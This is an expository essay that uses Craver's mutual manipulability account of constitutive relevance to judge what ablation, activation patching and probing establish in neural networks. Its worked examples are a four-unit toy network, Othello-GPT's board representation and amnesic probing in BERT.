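# Activation patching and ablation as tests of constitutive relevance

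## Constitutive relevance and interventions on neural networks

Constitutive relevance is the relation between a phenomenon and the parts of a system that belong to the mechanism responsible for it. The philosopher Carl Craver coined the term in 2007 in his work on explanation in neuroscience, where researchers regularly have to decide which cells or molecules in an animal contribute to a behaviour and which are merely present. The parts of an artificial neural network get their functions from training rather than from a programmer, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability face the same kind of decision when they try to work out which parts produce a given behaviour. Two of their most common experiments are ablation, which replaces a part's contribution with zero, an average or some unrelated value, and activation patching, which replaces it with the same part's contribution on a different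 input. These closely resemble the lesion and stimulation experiments on which Craver built his account, so the account can serve as a standard for what they establish.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the problem of deciding which neurons belong to a mechanism with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when touched on the head. Biologists know all of the worm's neurons and their connections, and they can follow this response from start to finish. Sensory neurons, including ALML and ALMR, convert the touch into an electrical signal, networks of other neurons pass the signal on, and the VA and DA motor neurons activate the muscles. The worm also has many other neurons. A wiring diagram narrows down which ones could be part of the mechanism, since a neuron with no route to the muscles could hardly contribute, but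 the diagram alone does not identify the neurons that do.

Constitutive relevance is always relative to a particular phenomenon. Craver and colleagues insist that every mechanism in the worm is a mechanism for something the worm does, and a neuron that matters for reversing may be idle when the worm feeds. Following Wesley Salmon, they also distinguish constitutive explanation, which identifies the parts and activities that make up an event, from etiological explanation, which traces the event's earlier causes, such as the worm's evolution and development.

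### Mutual manipulability

Craver's 2007 answer, mutual manipulability, takes its cue from the way neuroscientists run experiments. Let $X$ be a part, $\varphi$ its activity, $S$ the whole system and $\psi$ what the system does. In the example, the ALML neuron ($X$) fires ($\varphi$) and the worm ($S$) reverses ($\psi$). Craver holds that three conditions together suffice for $X$'s $\varphi$-ing to be constitutively relevant to $S$'s $\psi$-ing:

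1. $X$ is a part of $S$.
2. Under the conditions that the explanation is about, some change to $X$'s $\varphi$-ing changes $S$'s $\psi$-ing.
3. Under those same conditions, some change to $S$'s $\psi$-ing changes $X$'s $\varphi$-ing.

The second condition requires a bottom-up test, in which an experimenter destroys the ALML neuron, or drives it with an artificial current, and observes what the worm does. The third requires a top-down test, in which the experimenter taps the worm's head and records from ALML while the worm reverses.

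Neither recording a part nor removing it is enough alone to show that it is a component. A sterile effect changes when the phenomenon occurs but has no influence on it. In Craver's example, blood flow in the brain rises while a person performs a cognitive task, but preventing the rise would not stop the person from performing it. A researcher who only recorded would mistake blood flow for a component. A standing condition is something the mechanism needs, so removing it stops the phenomenon, but it stays the same whether or not the phenomenon occurs, so recording it would reveal no change.

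Craver also holds that a part can be judged irrelevant to a phenomenon if intervening on the part cannot change the phenomenon and manipulating the phenomenon cannot change the part. If only one of these changes is possible, the part's relevance remains undecided.

| Changing the part changes the phenomenon | Changing the phenomenon changes the part | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Relevant |
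| No | No | Irrelevant |
| Yes | No | Open (the pattern of a standing condition) |
| No | Yes | Open (the pattern of a sterile effect) |

Many commentators nonetheless read the criterion as necessary as well as sufficient. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, states it with an "iff". Write $B$ for success in the bottom-up test, $T$ for success in the top-down test and $R$ for relevance. Craver's rules are then

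$$(B \land T) \rightarrow R \qquad \text{and} \qquad (\lnot B \land \lnot T) \rightarrow \lnot R,$$

and these two do not add up to a biconditional. Craver and colleagues accuse Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini of having misplaced a negation in a paper of 2017, so that the second rule became $\lnot(B \land T) \rightarrow \lnot R$, under which a single failure proves irrelevance.

In *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, Baumgartner and Casini (2025) point out that Craver's book rules out blood flow as a component because it fails the bottom-up test, although it passes the top-down one. They have a point, since blood flow is a mixed case and Craver's own rule should have led him to leave it open. The rule as he states it yields only a weak necessary condition, that a relevant part must pass at least one of the two tests. An experimenter who follows it has to keep investigating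 a component that fails one test, whereas a stricter reading that requires passing both would let her discard it.

A more serious objection was that nobody could ever carry out the top-down test. Craver had explained "change" in terms of James Woodward's ideal interventions. An ideal intervention on one variable with respect to a second must affect the second only through the first. Baumgartner and Gebharter objected in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016) that a phenomenon contains its components. Nobody can alter a worm's reversing, for example, while leaving every part of the reversing as it was. Krickel lists three possibilities when the whole and a part change together: the whole changed the part, the part changed the whole, or the intervention changed both. The first two make constitution a kind of causation, which most mechanists reject because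 a cause must be distinct from its effect and a whole is not distinct from its parts. The third violates the definition of an ideal intervention. So either no part is ever constitutively relevant to anything, or constitution is a kind of causation, and Craver wanted to avoid both conclusions.

### Matched interlevel experiments

Craver and colleagues reply by redescribing the phenomenon. Following Totte Harinen and Prychitko (2019), in *The Causal Situationist Account of Constitutive Relevance*, they treat $\psi$-ing as a process that begins with an input, $\psi_{in}$ (the touch), and ends with an output, $\psi_{out}$ (the backward movement). Components are whatever lies causally between the two. On this description, tapping a worm's head is not an intervention on the whole reversal. The tap and the later firing of ALML are separate events, so there is no special puzzle about how the first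 causes the second.

The revised criterion goes by the name of matched interlevel experiments. It has four conditions, which jointly suffice for constitutive relevance:

- CR1i, the bottom-up inhibitory test: the experimenter brings about $\psi_{in}$ while preventing or inhibiting $X$'s $\varphi$-ing, and finds that $\psi_{out}$ changes or fails to occur.
- CR1e, the bottom-up excitatory test: the experimenter stimulates $X$'s $\varphi$-ing and detects $\psi_{out}$.
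- CR2*, the top-down test: the experimenter brings about $\psi_{in}$, detects $\psi_{out}$, and detects $X$'s $\varphi$-ing as well.
- Matching: the activities in the two bottom-up tests are of the same kind as the activity in the top-down test, and their ranges of values overlap.

Suppose every variable is either on or off, and consider the first three conditions. CR1i requires the output to be off when the input is on and the part is forced off, which tests whether the part is a necessary link between input and output. CR1e requires the output to be on when the part is forced on, which tests whether the part can drive the output. CR2* requires the part to be on when the input and output are both on, which tests whether the input drives the part on occasions when the output follows. The old requirement that $X$ be a part of $S$ is no longer needed, because $S$ now only names the collection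 of things that take part in the process.

Matching is required because two causal links can share a variable without forming a chain. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the ALML neuron fire faster, and overstimulating the neuron causes excitotoxicity, which damages the neuron and may kill it. But brushing the head can't kill the neuron, because the firing rates that do the damage are far higher than those the brushing causes. The two links can also involve different kinds of activity. Suppose that a touch makes some neuron fire in oscillating bursts, and that an experimenter then "activates" the same neuron with a steady train of spikes at 80 Hz and sees the worm turn. She learns little from this experiment about what the bursts do, because "activation" here covers two different activities. Craver and colleagues admit that they have no general account of when two activities are of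 the same kind or when their values overlap enough.

The 2021 revision answers the charge of incoherence, but Baumgartner and Casini deny that its conditions are sufficient. Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, argues that the conditions establish causal mediation, with nothing distinctively constitutive left over. The revision also has no rule for irrelevance. A part that fails one of the four conditions may still be a component, and the criterion doesn't settle whether it is, a gap that Baumgartner and Casini criticize at length. The 2007 rule, which requires both tests to fail, remains the only explicit guidance for negative findings.

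Craver and colleagues name two sorts of component that their own tests miss. One is the standing condition, which they believe every mechanism has. Their example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedal arms. The phenomenon is the conversion of pushing on the pedals into forward motion. The spindle passes every test, since it turns when the rider pedals, turning it by hand drives the chain, and blocking it stops the bicycle. The bracket passes only the inhibitory test. Removing it prevents pedalling from moving the bicycle, but the bracket does not change when the rider pedals, and it cannot be "excited" to make the bicycle roll along a flat road. Similarly, in the worm, the ALML neuron exists whether or not anyone touches the head.

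The other case is the kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood plasma alone, though both normally work at once. A surgeon who removes one and measures the plasma will find no change unless the body is under unusual strain, because the remaining kidney compensates. The removed kidney therefore fails the inhibitory test even though it was helping to regulate the plasma.

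### What there is to intervene on in a network

Philosophers have begun to apply this account to artificial systems. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers should study a sufficiently complex trained network as biologists study an organism, because its programmers chose the number of layers and the learning algorithm but not the organisation that emerged in training. Their main case is InceptionV1, an image classifier in which Chris Olah and colleagues found a group of curve-detecting neurons spread over five early layers and some 50,000 parameters. The team recorded how the neurons responded to natural images and synthetic shapes, which is top-down evidence in Craver's sense. They then set the weights of a replica by hand and found that it responded to the same images in much the same way. The replica fits neither half of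 mutual manipulability, but it is still good evidence about how the original works. This supports the modest claim that interlevel experiments are one of several ways to establish constitutive relevance.

A neural network computes in stages, called layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of earlier layers, using weights that are fixed after training. These numbers, called activations, vary with the input. In a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, text enters as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network keeps a list of numbers, the residual stream, for each token's position. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its results to it. Attention heads carry information from one position to another, while the other main units, the MLPs, work on each position separately. At the last position, the network converts the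 residual stream into a score, or logit, for every token that might come next. Here, a component is any part of a network that someone proposes as belonging to a mechanism, whether a single neuron, a head or a whole layer.

To say whether an intervention changed the output, experimenters need a measure. A common one is the logit difference: the logit $z_a$ of the right answer minus the logit $z_b$ of some chosen wrong answer. The network turns logits into probabilities by the formula $p(a) = e^{z_a} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The denominator is the same for every token and cancels in a ratio, so

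$$z_a - z_b = \log \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

Anything that raises both logits by the same amount leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the question is how a network arrives at Rome rather than Paris, a component that raises the logits of all city names equally will not affect the measurement.

Neural networks are far easier to experiment on than worms. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) describes them as complete causal graphs, which fully explain how any valid input turns into its output. An experimenter can read every activation, overwrite any of them, and let the rest of the computation run. An electrode may damage neighbouring tissue, but overwriting an activation changes only what the network computes from it, so Woodward's demand for surgical interventions is very easy to satisfy. Choosing which value to write in and which inputs to compare is still difficult.

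### Ablation and activation patching

Zero ablation replaces a component's activation with zeros, while mean ablation replaces it with the component's average over some set of inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes mean ablation as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation. The two methods can give different results for standing conditions. If a head's output is the same on every input in the set and later layers depend on it, zero ablation removes that output and breaks the behaviour, whereas mean ablation replaces the output with itself and leaves the behaviour unchanged.

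Activation patching takes the replacement from another run of the network. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate it with factual recall, and the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the network on the first prompt and store its activations. This is the source run.
3. Run the network on the second prompt, but overwrite the activation of one chosen component with the value from the source run. This is the base run.
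4. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", then repeat for the next component.

A finer variant, path patching, changes only the signal that one component sends to another.

The vocabulary varies from paper to paper. Heimersheim and Nanda say "destination" where others say "base", and they count ablation as a form of patching. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes to treat "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms and discusses ablation separately. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) still lists activation patching among the foundational techniques. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) classes it as a variant of causal mediation analysis and cites Judea Pearl. Craver and colleagues also cite Pearl's work on mediation when they explain what lies between an input and an output.

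With these procedures each test on the worm has a counterpart in a network.

| Condition | In the worm | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| CR2*, top-down | Tap the head and record from ALML | Run two contrasting inputs and compare the component's activations |
| CR1i, bottom-up inhibitory | Tap the head with ALML silenced | Run the input with the component ablated |
| CR1e, bottom-up excitatory | Drive ALML without a tap | Run the base input and patch in the component's value from the source run |
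| Matching | Drive ALML in the pattern that a tap causes | Patch in only values that real inputs cause |

Patching does better than the electrode on Matching. The patched value is one that the component took on an ordinary input, so patching a whole head or layer does not force it to an abnormal value, as an electrode can when it overstimulates a neuron. Zero ablation does not guarantee this, because the component may never output zeros on any text. A patched run still combines values from two inputs, perhaps in a way that no single input would. Heimersheim and Nanda claim only that patching between prompts tends to disturb a network's normal operation less than ablation does.

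A successful patch also provides some top-down evidence. If a component had the same activation in both runs, overwriting one value with the other would change nothing. So when patching a whole component changes the output, its activation must have differed between the two inputs, which is what the top-down test checks for. Ablation doesn't provide this evidence, because removing a component can break the behaviour whether or not its activation changes with the input.

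Conversely, patching between two inputs does not reveal how the network processes anything they share. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts will find components that handle the difference between Merkel and Biden, but it will miss those that deal with political leaders in general or with the fact that the answer is a country, which the network may need just as much. These components are standing conditions for this contrast, and a different contrast would make some of them active parts. For example, pairing the Colosseum prompt with an Italian translation locates what the network does with the language of the text, while changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" locates whatever selects the attribute to recall. Craver's point that there is no mechanism of the worm as such applies here too, because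 the experimenter fixes the phenomenon when she picks the pair of prompts.

Patching between two prompts of the same type inhibits and excites at once, because overwriting the Colosseum value with the Louvre value removes one piece of information and supplies another. Suppose, for example, that the logit difference between Rome and Paris is 4 on the unpatched Colosseum prompt and −4 on the Louvre prompt. If a patch brings it from 4 to 0, erasing the landmark alone could have had the same effect, so the result supports CR1i but provides little evidence about CR1e. Only a clear move below zero shows that the component can drive the output towards Paris.

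Often one prompt elicits the behaviour and the other, a corrupted version, does not. The direction of the patch then determines what is being tested. Copying a corrupted value into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, shows whether the component was necessary to maintain the behaviour. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run, or denoising, shows whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. They warn that neither result implies the other, and illustrate this with a small hypothetical network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts consist of random words. Noising finds both the head and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output in a corrupted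 run gives the neuron "Nobel" without "Peace". The head is active, responds to the input and is necessary for the behaviour, but it fails the excitatory test because it works jointly with something else. This is a third way for a component to fail, different from those of the bracket and the kidney.

Redundancy reverses the pattern. If either of two heads is enough for the output, noising one of them changes nothing, while denoising either one restores the behaviour. Some networks also contain backup heads, which contribute little until another head is disrupted and then take over part of its work. Unlike a pair of kidneys, which share the load from the start, a backup head compensates because of the experiment itself. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a paper by McGrath and colleagues found that the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, in which case ablating the main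 head reveals only about 30% of what it was contributing.

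## A four-unit network on which the tests disagree

The tests are easiest to compare on a network small enough to work through by hand. Let the input $x$ be 0 or 1, and let four hidden units take the values

$$a = x, \qquad s = x, \qquad d = 0, \qquad k = 1.$$

The output is

$$y = k \cdot a + 2d.$$

Units $d$ and $k$ have the same value whatever the input, and $s$ does not appear in the formula for $y$, so changing $s$ cannot affect the output. The phenomenon to explain is that the network copies its input, so $y = 1$ when $x = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $x = 0$.

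The network is an illustration, not a published result, but three of its units, $s$, $d$ and $a$, match a published toy network. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) use that network, with hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and output weights $(0, 2, 1)$, in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* to explain how patching can mislead. The fourth unit, $k$, adds a part that never changes but that the output depends on, which their network lacks.

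### Running the tests

The top-down test compares a unit's values on the two inputs. The inhibitory test sets the unit to zero while $x = 1$, when $y$ would otherwise be 1. The excitatory test starts from $x = 0$, when $y$ would otherwise be 0, and raises the unit's value: $a$ and $s$ to 1, $d$ to 0.5, and $k$, which is already at 1, to 2. Patching copies each unit's value from one run into the other, in both directions.

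| Unit | Input goes from 0 to 1 | Zero ablation at $x = 1$ | Driving at $x = 0$ | Patch from $x = 1$ into $x = 0$ | Patch from $x = 0$ into $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | unit goes from 0 to 1 | $y$ falls to 0 | $y$ rises to 1 | $y$ rises to 1 | $y$ falls to 0 |
| $s$ | unit goes from 0 to 1 | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| $d$ | unit stays at 0 | no effect | $y$ rises to 1 | no effect | no effect |
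| $k$ | unit stays at 1 | $y$ falls to 0 | no effect | no effect | no effect |

The input contrast picks out $a$ and $s$, zero ablation picks out $a$ and $k$, driving picks out $a$ and $d$, and patching picks out $a$ alone.

Unit $s$ is a sterile effect. Its value equals $a$ and $y$ on both inputs, so recordings cannot distinguish it from $a$, the unit that sets $y$. Craver (2002), in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, describes the same risk in a 1971 experiment. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory, while rats explored a maze, and found neurons that fire when the rat enters a particular place facing a particular way. Later researchers could predict a rat's path from such recordings, but Craver points out that the firing and the navigation might both be effects of a common cause, in which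 case the firing would be incidental. In the four-unit network, $x$ is such a common cause, since it sets $s$ directly and sets $y$ through $a$.

Setting unit $d$ to 0.5 produces $y = 1$ without any contribution from the input, but neither input moves $d$ from 0. It therefore fails the top-down test. It also fails Matching, because the experimenter imposed a value that the network does not produce. The experimenter has found a way to control the output that the network itself does not use. Craver recounts a stimulation experiment in mice that gives stronger evidence. The researchers altered adult mice to make more of a receptor subunit that predominates in young mice, and the altered animals learned faster and remembered for longer. Their synapses also strengthened much as those of young mice do, so the intervention put the mechanism into something close to a state that mice normally pass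 through.

Unit $k$ is a standing condition, like the bottom bracket of the bicycle. Removing it stops the network from copying a 1, but driving it at $x = 0$ has no effect on the output, because it multiplies a zero. The analogy is imperfect because $k$ can also change the size of an output that $a$ has already started. At $x = 1$, setting $k$ to 2 gives $y = 2$, whereas enlarging the bracket does not make the bicycle go farther.

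Craver's 2007 criterion does not separate $d$ from $k$. Its bottom-up test requires only that some change to the part changes the phenomenon, so both units pass it, and both fail the top-down test. The 2021 revision separates them by splitting the bottom-up test, since $k$ passes only the inhibitory half and $d$ only the excitatory half. If we exclude the experiment on $d$ because no input produces $d = 0.5$, we must also exclude the experiment on $k$, because no input produces $k = 0$. Then $k$ would fail both the bottom-up and top-down tests and be irrelevant under Craver's rule, although the network could not copy its input without it.

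Formally, then, $a$ is relevant and the tests leave the other three units undecided, but the equations are enough to classify them. Craver and colleagues count even the bracket as lying causally between input and output, because it belongs to an event on the way from one to the other. By that standard, $a$ and $k$ are both components, since the multiplication that yields $y$ involves both. No path leads from $s$ to the output or from the input to $d$, so neither $s$ nor $d$ lies between input and output.

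Zero ablation happens to give this answer here, but it would not after a small change to the network. Suppose that the output also included a constant $b = 3$. Zeroing $b$ at $x = 1$ would lower $y$ from 4 to 1, yet $y$ would still rise by 1 whenever $x$ did. To tell $b$ from $k$, an experimenter has to ablate each of them on both inputs and compare the two outputs. Ablating $k$ removes the difference between the outputs, while ablating $b$ leaves it unchanged.

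### Two tests in one number

Makelov and colleagues name two things that a patch needs if it is to have an effect. The two prompts must activate the patched part differently, and changing the part must be able to change the output. These are the top-down and the bottom-up requirement. In a formula that Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, derive for patches in general, they appear as two factors. For a single unit $u$ it reads

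$$\text{effect of patching } u \;\approx\; \frac{\partial y}{\partial u} \cdot \Delta u,$$

where $\Delta u$ is the unit's value in the source run minus its value in the base run, and $\partial y / \partial u$ is the slope of the output with respect to the unit, taken halfway between the two runs. The approximation is good when the change is small. For patches from $x = 1$ into $x = 0$ in the four-unit network, it happens to be exact.

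| Unit | Change between runs, $\Delta u$ | Slope of the output, $\partial y / \partial u$ | Effect of the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $s$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $d$ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| $k$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

(The slope for $k$ is the value of $a$, which is 0 in one run and 1 in the other.)

A successful patch therefore lets us answer two questions at once. Patching $a$ in both directions covers both the inhibitory and excitatory tests, so two short runs satisfy three of the four conditions for matched interlevel experiments. The procedure also satisfies the fourth, Matching, as it does for any whole unit patched from an ordinary run.

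Tanyel and Ayvaz also prove that, to the same approximation, the effects of patching separate parts of a state add up to the effect of replacing the whole state. In the example, the four effects sum to 1, which is the entire difference between the two outputs. Patching $a$ accounts for all of that difference, so patching $k$ has no effect, even though the two outputs would be the same if $k$ were zero.

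Matching holds only for the patched unit. After patching $a$ from $x = 1$ into $x = 0$, the network has $a = 1$ and $s = 0$, a combination that neither input produces. This doesn't affect the output here because no downstream unit takes $s$ as input. But a later unit that computed $a - s$ would be 0 on every ordinary input and 1 in the patched run. If that unit fed into the output, the patch would seem to reveal an influence of $a$ that never occurs on ordinary inputs.

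*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports an argument by Chan and colleagues that ablating with either zeros or averages takes a network too far from activations it could really have. How far depends on the unit. Zero is an ordinary value for $a$, so zero-ablating $a$ at $x = 1$ is the same experiment as patching it from $x = 0$. The average of $a$, 0.5, never normally occurs, and imposing it produces $y = 0.5$, an output the network never normally gives. In contrast, $k$ normally takes its average value and is never zero.

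### Reading a null result

The patching columns of the results show zero for $s$, $d$ and $k$, although the three units differ. Unit $s$ changed but could not affect the output, $d$ could have affected the output but did not change, and $k$ did not change although the output depended on it throughout. A unit that was both constant and unconnected would also give zero. Two units can each give zero even when a combination of them does not, since patching along a direction that mixes $s$ and $d$ changes the output.

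A null result therefore shows only that a unit failed at least one of the two tests. A researcher who drops every unit with a null patching result treats one failed test as proof of irrelevance, which Craver's 2007 rule does not allow.

The usual term, "dormant", makes this mistake easier to make. Makelov and colleagues call a part of a network dormant if patching in values from ordinary inputs almost never changes the output, but some other value would change it substantially. They have units like $d$ in mind. Taken literally, the definition also covers $k$, although the network relies on $k$ every time it outputs a 1. Patching $k$ between runs replaces 1 with 1, but setting it to 0 at $x = 1$ destroys the behaviour.

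A unit that differs between the runs and affects the output can also give a null result. If the network has a second input $z$ and $k = z$, we can compare a run in which $x$ and $z$ are both 1 with a run in which both are 0. Like the neuron in the "Nobel Peace" example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the product $k \cdot a$ is now nonzero only when both units are active. Copying a single 1 into the run of zeros does not change $y$, while copying a single 0 into the run of ones lowers $y$ from 1 to 0. The product formula is no longer exact, because it assigns each unit an effect of 0.5, which patching would not measure in either direction. Still, patching with these inputs can show that $k$ matters, which the original pair of inputs could not show in either direction.

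A researcher could remove much of the ambiguity by separately reporting, alongside each patching effect, how much the unit differed between the runs and how the output responded when she set the unit to other values. The first measurement takes almost no extra computation, since she already needs the activations from the source run and can store those from the base run as well. The second takes a gradient or some extra runs. She would then know what to try next. Further patching of a unit like $s$ on this task is pointless, though the unit may affect some other output. For a unit like $d$, she could search for another input that changes its value. For a unit like $k$, she could use a contrast in which it varies or ablate it on both inputs.

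Craver gives a more general reason for keeping the kinds of evidence apart. He argues that none can be judged adequately in isolation, because each has weaknesses that the others correct. Recording can make a by-product look like a component. Deleting something can do unintended damage. For example, researchers who removed a receptor gene from part of the hippocampus impaired the mice's spatial learning, but the removal might also have harmed the cells in other ways. Stimulation helps rule out both errors. A single patching score makes this cross-checking difficult, because a reader cannot recover two factors from their product when the product is zero.

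In a real network, neither half would be a clean 0 or 1. Almost any change of prompt shifts almost every later activation a little, so it is more useful to ask whether a unit changed by much compared with its ordinary variation. Makelov and colleagues make a similar comparison when they suspect that a patch works through a dormant part. They compare how widely ordinary examples spread along that part and along the part that is disconnected from the output. The output's response also depends on the value imposed and on the run in which the experimenter imposes it. In the four-unit network, for example, the slope for $k$ is 0 when $x = 0$ and 1 when $x = 1$.

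## Othello-GPT: reading a board state and then editing it

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) tested the two halves of mutual manipulability in separate experiments in *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello and looked for the state of the board in its activations. They then altered the activations to represent a different board and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match.

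In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the middle. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of the discs, which depend on all the flips so far.

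Othello-GPT takes a list of the squares played so far in a game and is trained to predict the next one. It has one token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc, and it receives no rules and no picture of the board. It has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers at each position. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because a copy trained without one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%. The phenomenon here is the prediction of legal moves, and the proposed component is an encoding of the board.

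### Reading the board

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, while the network stays fixed. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take weighted sums of the activations, never got below a 20% error rate, not much better than the 27–29% they reached on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got down to 1.7% at layer 7, compared with 26.2% on the random network. Li and colleagues concluded that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

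A year later Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a linear encoding after all by changing the labels. They classified each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the viewpoint of the player about to move, and linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy. A little algebra explains the earlier failure. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let $p$ be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

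$$c = m \cdot p.$$

No weighted sum of $m$ and $p$ equals their product, so a linear probe can fail to find $c$ in a network that encodes both $m$ and $p$. A top-down test can therefore come out negative simply because the experimenter picked the wrong variable.

A high probe score can mislead too, if the input gives most of the answer away. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how well a classifier can do if it knows which player placed each disc but never works out a flip. It gets 80% of squares right. The linear black/white probe gets only 74%, so disc placement alone accounts for its score. For the others, Garg reports the share of the remaining room for improvement that the probe recovers:

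$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}.$$

The linear mine/yours probe has a floor of 81% and an accuracy of nearly 99%, so it recovers 92% of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. Garg's non-linear black/white probe recovers only 45% of its gap, but it had far less training data than the original probe. Li and colleagues reported an accuracy of 98.3%, which would recover about nine tenths of the gap above the same floor if the two sets of positions are comparable. The activations do carry the effect of the flips, and the evidence is clearest for the mine/yours encoding.

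Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, retrained seven language models on Othello and found that a linear map could align the board features of one model with those of another. They call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier studies provide. The alignment makes it less likely that the board features are an artefact of probing, but the comparison is still between recorded activations, so the models could all carry board information that none of them uses.

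### Information that a network does not use

Probing is only a top-down test, so a sterile effect such as unit $s$ in the four-unit network would pass it. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare a probe to an apparatus that uses the ripples on a pond to work out which block letters someone has thrown in. The ripples carry that information, but the pond doesn't use it.

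Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, found a case of this kind in BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Their method removes a property from the activations and measures what happens to the predictions. They train a linear probe for the property, delete the directions the probe relies on, train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does appreciably better than always guessing the commonest answer. For an activation $h$ and a single direction $w$ of length 1, the deletion is

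$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w,$$

which leaves $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input. As a control, they delete the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Words correct after removing the property | Words correct after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
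| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe can tell whether a word starts a phrase with 85% accuracy, while always giving the same answer would get 59%. Yet deleting this information does not reduce word-prediction accuracy. Across the six properties Elazar and colleagues studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion. They suggest that an earlier part of BERT may already have used the phrase boundaries, so the null result covers only the final step from the activations to the words. When they hid the word to be predicted, as BERT's training does, the deletion lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, compared with about 0.3 for deleting random directions.

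The positive results have since become less secure. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared the original deletion method with two newer ones, and in two of three cases random deletions did more damage than the original method. By Elazar and colleagues' own rule, such a result is no evidence that the network uses the property. The newer methods removed information more precisely and did not have this problem. Imprecision matters less for the phrase boundaries, where even a crude deletion did no harm. But deletion stops once linear probes can no longer detect a property, and the property can survive in a form that they miss, as the colours of Othello discs do.

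### Editing the board

Li and colleagues tested use by writing a different board into the activations. They picked one square, say a white disc on E6, and ran the probe in reverse. In training, the activations stay fixed while the probe's weights change. Here the weights stayed fixed, and gradient descent changed the activation $x$ until the probe reported a black disc:

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x, B')}{\partial x},$$

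where $B'$ is the board with the changed square, $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's answer is from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. They made this edit at the last position in the move list, at layer 4 and again at every later layer, and then let the network predict.

If $N$ moves are legal on the edited board, the score is the number of illegal moves among the network's top $N$ predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler edit, adding the probe's "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer.

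| Edit | Average errors, no edit | Gradient edit | Adding a direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: change a square, board reachable in play | 2.68 | 0.12 | – |
| Li and colleagues: change a square, board unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 | – |
| Nanda and colleagues: flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Because both lists have $N$ entries, every wrong inclusion comes with an omission, so any case with a mistake has at least 2 errors. An average of 0.12 therefore means the predictions were perfect for at least about 94% of boards. This result supports both bottom-up conditions. An edit that only destroyed information about E6 could stop the network from predicting moves that were legal before, but it would not make the network predict the newly legal ones. Craver's criterion requires only some change in the output, whereas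 here the rules of Othello determined which change to expect.

The edits also show how hard it is to say which part of the network is the component. In an example from Li and colleagues, a disc edited at one layer reverted to its original colour at the next, presumably because that layer drew on the move list, which the edit had not changed. The change persisted only after repeated edits. Editing only the deepest layers changed the probe's output but not the moves, because too little computation remained to act on the new board. For predicting the next move, the board encoding at those layers behaves as a sterile effect, even though the probes were most accurate at layer 7. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the residual stream to scratch paper on which many layers write and read, and concludes that reading one layer can be enough to find the board, while controlling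 it may take edits at several. The best candidate for a component is therefore the board encoding across the middle and later layers, rather than at any single layer.

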